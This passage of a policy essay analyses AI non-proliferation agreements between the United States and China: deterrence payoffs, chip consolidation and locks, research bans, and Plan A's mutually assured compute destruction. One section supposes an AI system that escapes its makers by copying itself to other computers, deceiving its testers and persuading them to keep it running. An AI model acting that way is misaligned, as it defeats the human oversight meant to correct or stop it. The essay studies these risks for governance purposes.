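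All of these replies are about what AI can do, but deterrence depends on what governments think it can do. Karl Mueller makes this point in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Even if Fearon is right that nobody will ever carry out a disarming strike, a government could still cheat because it expected to be the first. Its rivals could also attack too early because they feared it would succeed. An agreement would be safer if military planners on both sides had examined Fearon's argument and found it convincing.

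If nuclear weapons protect every major power from conquest, as Fearon argues, they also protect a cheat from punishment, which makes cheating harder to deter. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk gets its way. Governments that expected a cheat to dominate them forever might run very high risks to stop it. If they agreed with Fearon, they would see less at stake and risk less, though the cheat would also have less to gain.

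### If the system escapes its makers

In the scenarios so far, the cheater keeps control of the AI system it builds, but it might lose control. A system with aims of its own could copy itself to other computers, deceive the people testing it, or persuade them to leave it running. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

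If an AI system escaped from a secret laboratory, punishing the laboratory's owner would not recapture the system, even if other governments found the laboratory the next morning and agreed at once on who was to blame. The harm would also fall on countries that had kept the agreement and on those that had never had a say in it.

A self-interested government counts only its own share of that harm. In Gan's baseline, a country that secretly advances alone raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. It ends up 0.7 better off than if it had complied, while its rival, if it doesn't find out in time, ends up 1.9 worse off. The danger deters cheating only if the government believes the risk is large enough to cancel its own gain. If it put the risk of advancing alone at 34% or more, it would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

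Fear of losing control of the AI deters cheating much less when the prize is bigger. Suppose permanent dominance is worth 100 and losing control is worth nothing. A government that saw a 50% chance of losing control would still value a successful violation at 50, and inspectors would need a 97% chance of catching the violation in time to deter it. If the government saw a 90% chance of losing control, inspectors would need an 83% chance. Fear alone would be enough only if the government put the chance of losing control above 97.5%.

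Only a reckless government would gamble on such odds, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Germany had already lost the war by the time of that test. A government that dismissed the danger would be even harder to deter, because it would see a secret superintelligence as a prize that carried no risk.

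One can also draw the opposite conclusion, because governments would sign a strict agreement only if AI frightened them, and frightened governments have less reason to cheat. Slowing or dismantling much of their own AI industries would be expensive for the United States and China, so if both had done it, each would have evidence that the other was serious.

However, fear of AI affects where governments set the limit as well as whether they keep to it. If both think AI is very dangerous, they will choose a low limit. Going slightly past a low limit adds only a little danger, which everyone shares, and gives the cheating government an advantage it doesn't share. Fear should therefore discourage a secret dash to superintelligence much more than it discourages a small violation, even though a series of small violations could also lead to superintelligence.

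The agreement would also depend more on fear of superintelligence if both governments learned of an algorithm that let it run on so little computing power that it could be hidden. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A points out that the agreement would then survive only if each government were so convinced of the danger that it would refuse to run such a system whatever the other did. Signing a treaty takes much less conviction, since a government that signs at least gets its rival's promise in return.

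### Why the leader might stay out

A country that expects to win a lasting monopoly may never join the agreement. Daley argues that such a country has no incentive to accept monitoring, because monitoring would warn its rivals and so weaken its advantage. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. That shared acceptance may be missing in a race for a lasting monopoly, and Daley says verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint".

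Under Gan's payoffs, complying with an agreement that gives each country half the control over the future is worth 2.5. A leading country certain of winning full control in a race would value racing at 2.2 if racing carried a 40% risk of catastrophe. It would gain only 0.3 by signing, and even the minimum monitoring in the baseline would reduce its payoff by 0.86, so it would refuse. If it thought racing was no more dangerous than pausing, it would value racing at 3.7 and refuse even if monitoring didn't reduce its payoff.

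The agreement could instead let the leader keep its advantage, as in Gan's game, where a pause is assumed to preserve each country's share of control. The leader then has a good reason to sign, but the follower has less to lose by cheating. If the leader's share is 90% instead of 50%, the detection probability needed to deter the follower rises from 32% to 68%, which is well above what the follower would pay for.

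## Limits that lengthen the time available

Prevention and detection usually work together. A determined government may be able to get around a limit, but if doing so takes another year, inspectors have another year to notice. If other governments have a 15% chance each year of finding a hidden project and need 12 weeks to respond, stretching the project from one year to two raises their chance of stopping it from 12% to 25%, even without better instruments. The 2015 limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium similarly stretched its breakout time to about a year.

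### Fewer sites and fewer new chips

Gathering chips into monitored sites adds a step to cheating, because a cheat must either train a model in front of inspectors or first get the chips out. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each country 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. After that, countries must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

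The 120 days also give a government time to hide chips, and inspectors might not notice if the government deliberately searched its own territory poorly. Consolidation does little to slow a government that openly expels the inspectors, since its chips are already wired together and running. But it makes the chips easier for someone else to disable. As *How to Catch a GPU* points out, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

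Tracking new chips keeps a hidden stock from growing, while halting production would stop total compute from growing. In Gan's model of a pause, the response window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If that growth stopped on the first day, Gan's equations imply that a follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause had lasted. A halt is feasible because so few factories make the essential parts, and the MIRI draft would require one at any plant that inspectors could not track. It would burden everyone who wants more AI, including for harmless uses, and would do nothing about chips that a state has already hidden.

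Inspectors who cannot tell what a cluster is doing could also insist that its owner switch it off. This is the most reliable way to stop forbidden work at a known site, but it adds little to breakout time because the owner can switch the chips back on. Its main value is that inspectors would notice at once if the owner did so.

Scrapping the chips and the factories would add far more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They chose not to propose this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

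### Locks and research bans

A lock built into a chip could stop it from running without permission. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project describes one version in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview about Plan A. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. A covert project that obtained these chips would have to break the lock before using them.

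Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable state that fears being caught would take two to five years to develop. Weaker ones might be ready in months. Adding locks to existing chips could take another one or two years. One drawback is that the locks give each country a way to shut down part of its rival's economy. Also, if a state has secretly learned to break a lock, the lock adds no time, but other governments will go on planning as if it did.

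Research bans add time by slowing the fall in the compute that a dangerous model requires. They also guard against sudden drops. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold. A similar discovery would shorten a 290-day training run to 40 days, and might do so before inspectors had heard of it.

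The draft would therefore limit developers to approved methods in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A small group that needs few chips could still evade the ban.

### How much time each measure adds

Gan calculates how much limits on a follower's research or copying would lengthen the 12 months it would otherwise take to catch up with a paused leader. Halving the rate at which algorithms spread to the follower, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, adds 2.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, for example by restricting its supply of chips, adds 1.3 months.

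The second figure understates the value of chip limits because it describes the start of a pause, when slower growth has not had time to make a difference. Slower growth matters more each month. The table shows how long the agreement could last with each change. The entries marked "about" come from applying Gan's equations to cases that Gan does not work out.

| Change | Time to catch up at the start | Last month the agreement can hold |
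|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Algorithms spread half as fast | 14.9 months | About 23 |
| The follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | About 24 |
| The follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | About 42 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 12.0 months | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 months | 31.8 |

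The response window would stay long enough for 42 months, which is longer than the 36 months planned for Gan's pause. Secrecy adds more time at first, but slower compute growth keeps the agreement going much longer.

Joint safety research and cheaper monitoring let the agreement work with a shorter response window, although they don't slow the follower. In Gan's example, matching the leader's safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during a pause from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. As a result, the shortest workable window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4.

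The benefit disappears if verifying the safety research makes monitoring more than 27% more expensive. This verification may also be hard to do well. Kokotajlo warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that a company might claim to be doing harmless safety research while training a far more powerful AI, and that only an expert might notice.

Secrecy has a similar problem, because it hides research from inspectors as well as rivals. Plan A instead requires companies to publish what happens in their research data centers in close to real time. Kokotajlo argues that competitors and other governments would spot a violation much sooner than auditors who visited once a month. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence services have already deeply penetrated the American AI companies. If he is right, companies that tried to keep their algorithms secret would lose public scrutiny without hiding much from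 China.

Slowing the follower could even shorten the agreement. A leader with a safer lead might expect to win a larger share of control over the future in a race, which leaves the follower with less to gain from complying. Suppose halving the spread of algorithms also raised the leader's expected share from 50% to 55%. By Gan's equations, the agreement would then end around month 16, almost three months earlier than if nobody had tightened security.

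A pause of less than a year would keep the leader ahead even if inspectors missed cheating by the follower, because the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries, with safety research, reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause reduces it to 7%. However, the short pause protects only the leader, because a leader that cheated could use the year to get much further ahead.

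### Data centers within a rival's reach

Plan A would let the United States and China build huge numbers of new chips, which would make a race much faster if the deal broke down. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country destroy the other's new data centers. One way to do this is to use locks that need the rival's code. The other is to build the data centers abroad, within the rival's reach. The United States might put its new ones in Mongolia, and China might put its own in Canada.

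If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the sites near its borders. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips first so the enemy couldn't take them, which would have the same effect. He thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers outside Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centers away from cities, but they don't suggest moving them to other countries. Scher and colleagues include no such rule in their draft because they think governments could probably shut down data centers without much harm to people nearby.

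The host countries would have to agree, and they would gain some control over the chips. Kokotajlo thinks some of them would welcome this. A harder problem is whether anyone would carry out the threat.

Tom Davidson raises this doubt in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, but under Plan A it would also discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centers and lose its own to retaliation, or join the race and keep them. China would also have to destroy American factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild, so enforcing the deal could mean destroying most of both economies.

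Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the high cost is intentional, because governments should not destroy each other's compute over a trade dispute. They would do it only to stop something they feared more. He accepts that they might not act if a rival had a fairly convincing argument that its project was safe. This is a serious gap, since a government that breaks the deal is likely to have such an argument.

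Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but people would lose their last chance to catch a false alarm.

### Is it safer to store chips or to scrap them?

Davidson's main criticism of Plan A is that it builds up the compute that would drive the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. The plan slows software progress from about 2030 but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

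These figures depend on how strongly compute speeds up research. Under the square-root rule that Gan uses, the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Either way, governments that needed 12 weeks to respond would act far too late. A cheat could also start using all the algorithms that regulators had judged too dangerous, because Plan A requires companies to publish them.

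How much this matters depends on what would happen without the stored chips. Davidson notes that if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up a hundredfold could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, the stored chips could cause one.

Forethought proposes instead to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. A country that broke this deal would have to build data centers before it could develop AI much faster, which would give others time to react. Governments could also change their minds more easily, since they could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that better algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects.

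Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks safer kinds of AI may be less efficient. If a safe method needed ten times as much compute, a country with plenty of chips could still use it.

Some people would go further and dismantle the chips that already exist. This would most lengthen the time an open breakout takes, but it would also make any hidden stock more valuable. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A hidden stock of one million chips would be about 5% of today's total, but nearly all the AI compute in the world if everyone else scrapped theirs.

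Kokotajlo makes a related argument against shutting AI development down. Under Plan A, the legal projects can go just fast enough to stay ahead of any covert one. If the legal projects all stopped, a large covert project could eventually build something dangerous with nobody ahead of it. Scrapping chips is therefore safest if inspectors can first find almost all of them. If they can't, keeping monitored chips gives some protection, as long as the stockpile doesn't become the greater danger.

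### The margin in each proposal

The three agreements leave very different distances between what they permit and what everyone fears.

| Agreement | Where development stops | What uses up the margin |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training runs of 10^24 FLOP, with a ban on research into better methods | Secret research, and delay before signing |
| Plan A | AI about as capable as the best human experts, until it is safe to go on | Growing compute, if nobody would destroy it |
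| Warning-only agreement | Nowhere | Every lawful advance |

The MIRI draft keeps the widest margin. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models in August 2025, to allow for improvements in algorithms. They compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the major naval powers scrap dozens of existing large warships. If the limits proved too high, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change.

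But the margin starts from the best AI that exists when the agreement begins. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the 10^24 limit, and many of their developers had published the weights, so nobody could recall those models. Models have improved a great deal since. The chips would also remain, so a country that openly left the agreement with a million H100-equivalents could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about three days. The margin therefore consists mainly of discoveries that nobody has made yet, which inspectors cannot count.

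Plan A keeps a wide margin against a covert project, which would have few chips and many legal competitors. Its margin is much thinner if the deal collapses, because it pauses just short of superintelligence while compute keeps growing. *AI 2040* therefore needs its destruction mechanism, whereas the MIRI draft relies more on stopping early.

The warning-only agreement leaves other governments almost no time to spare. Suppose a company declares a run of 10^26 FLOP two weeks in advance and then trains on 100,000 chips for 29 days. Other governments would have about six weeks' notice before the run finished, and no right under the agreement to stop it. Such an agreement might still be useful as a first step. Scher and colleagues would introduce their own treaty in stages, beginning with measures to build trust and make AI development more transparent.

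### Who gives up a lead?

The leading country has the most obvious reason to object to these limits. Scher and colleagues say their draft gives up the American lead in AI, but consider this better than racing. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Davidson has the same worry about Plan A. Before the deal, the United States has ten times as much compute as China. By 2040 it has less than twice as much, and China has access to all the published algorithms. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed the new data centers, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. If the data centers were destroyed, the countries would fall back on chips stored since before the deal. That would restore the ten-to-one ratio, but China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson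 still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

Kokotajlo answers that the United States stays ahead in compute throughout. He also argues that slowing American AI is the most effective way to slow Chinese AI, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying. The second argument holds only if he is right about the copying, which nobody has measured.

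A follower has the opposite complaint, that a freeze would keep it in second place permanently. The leader can impose some limits without the follower's consent, as the United States has done with chip exports, but this can make an agreement harder to verify. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that smuggling could prevent a deal that both governments wanted, because China cannot declare chips that its government cannot find. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.
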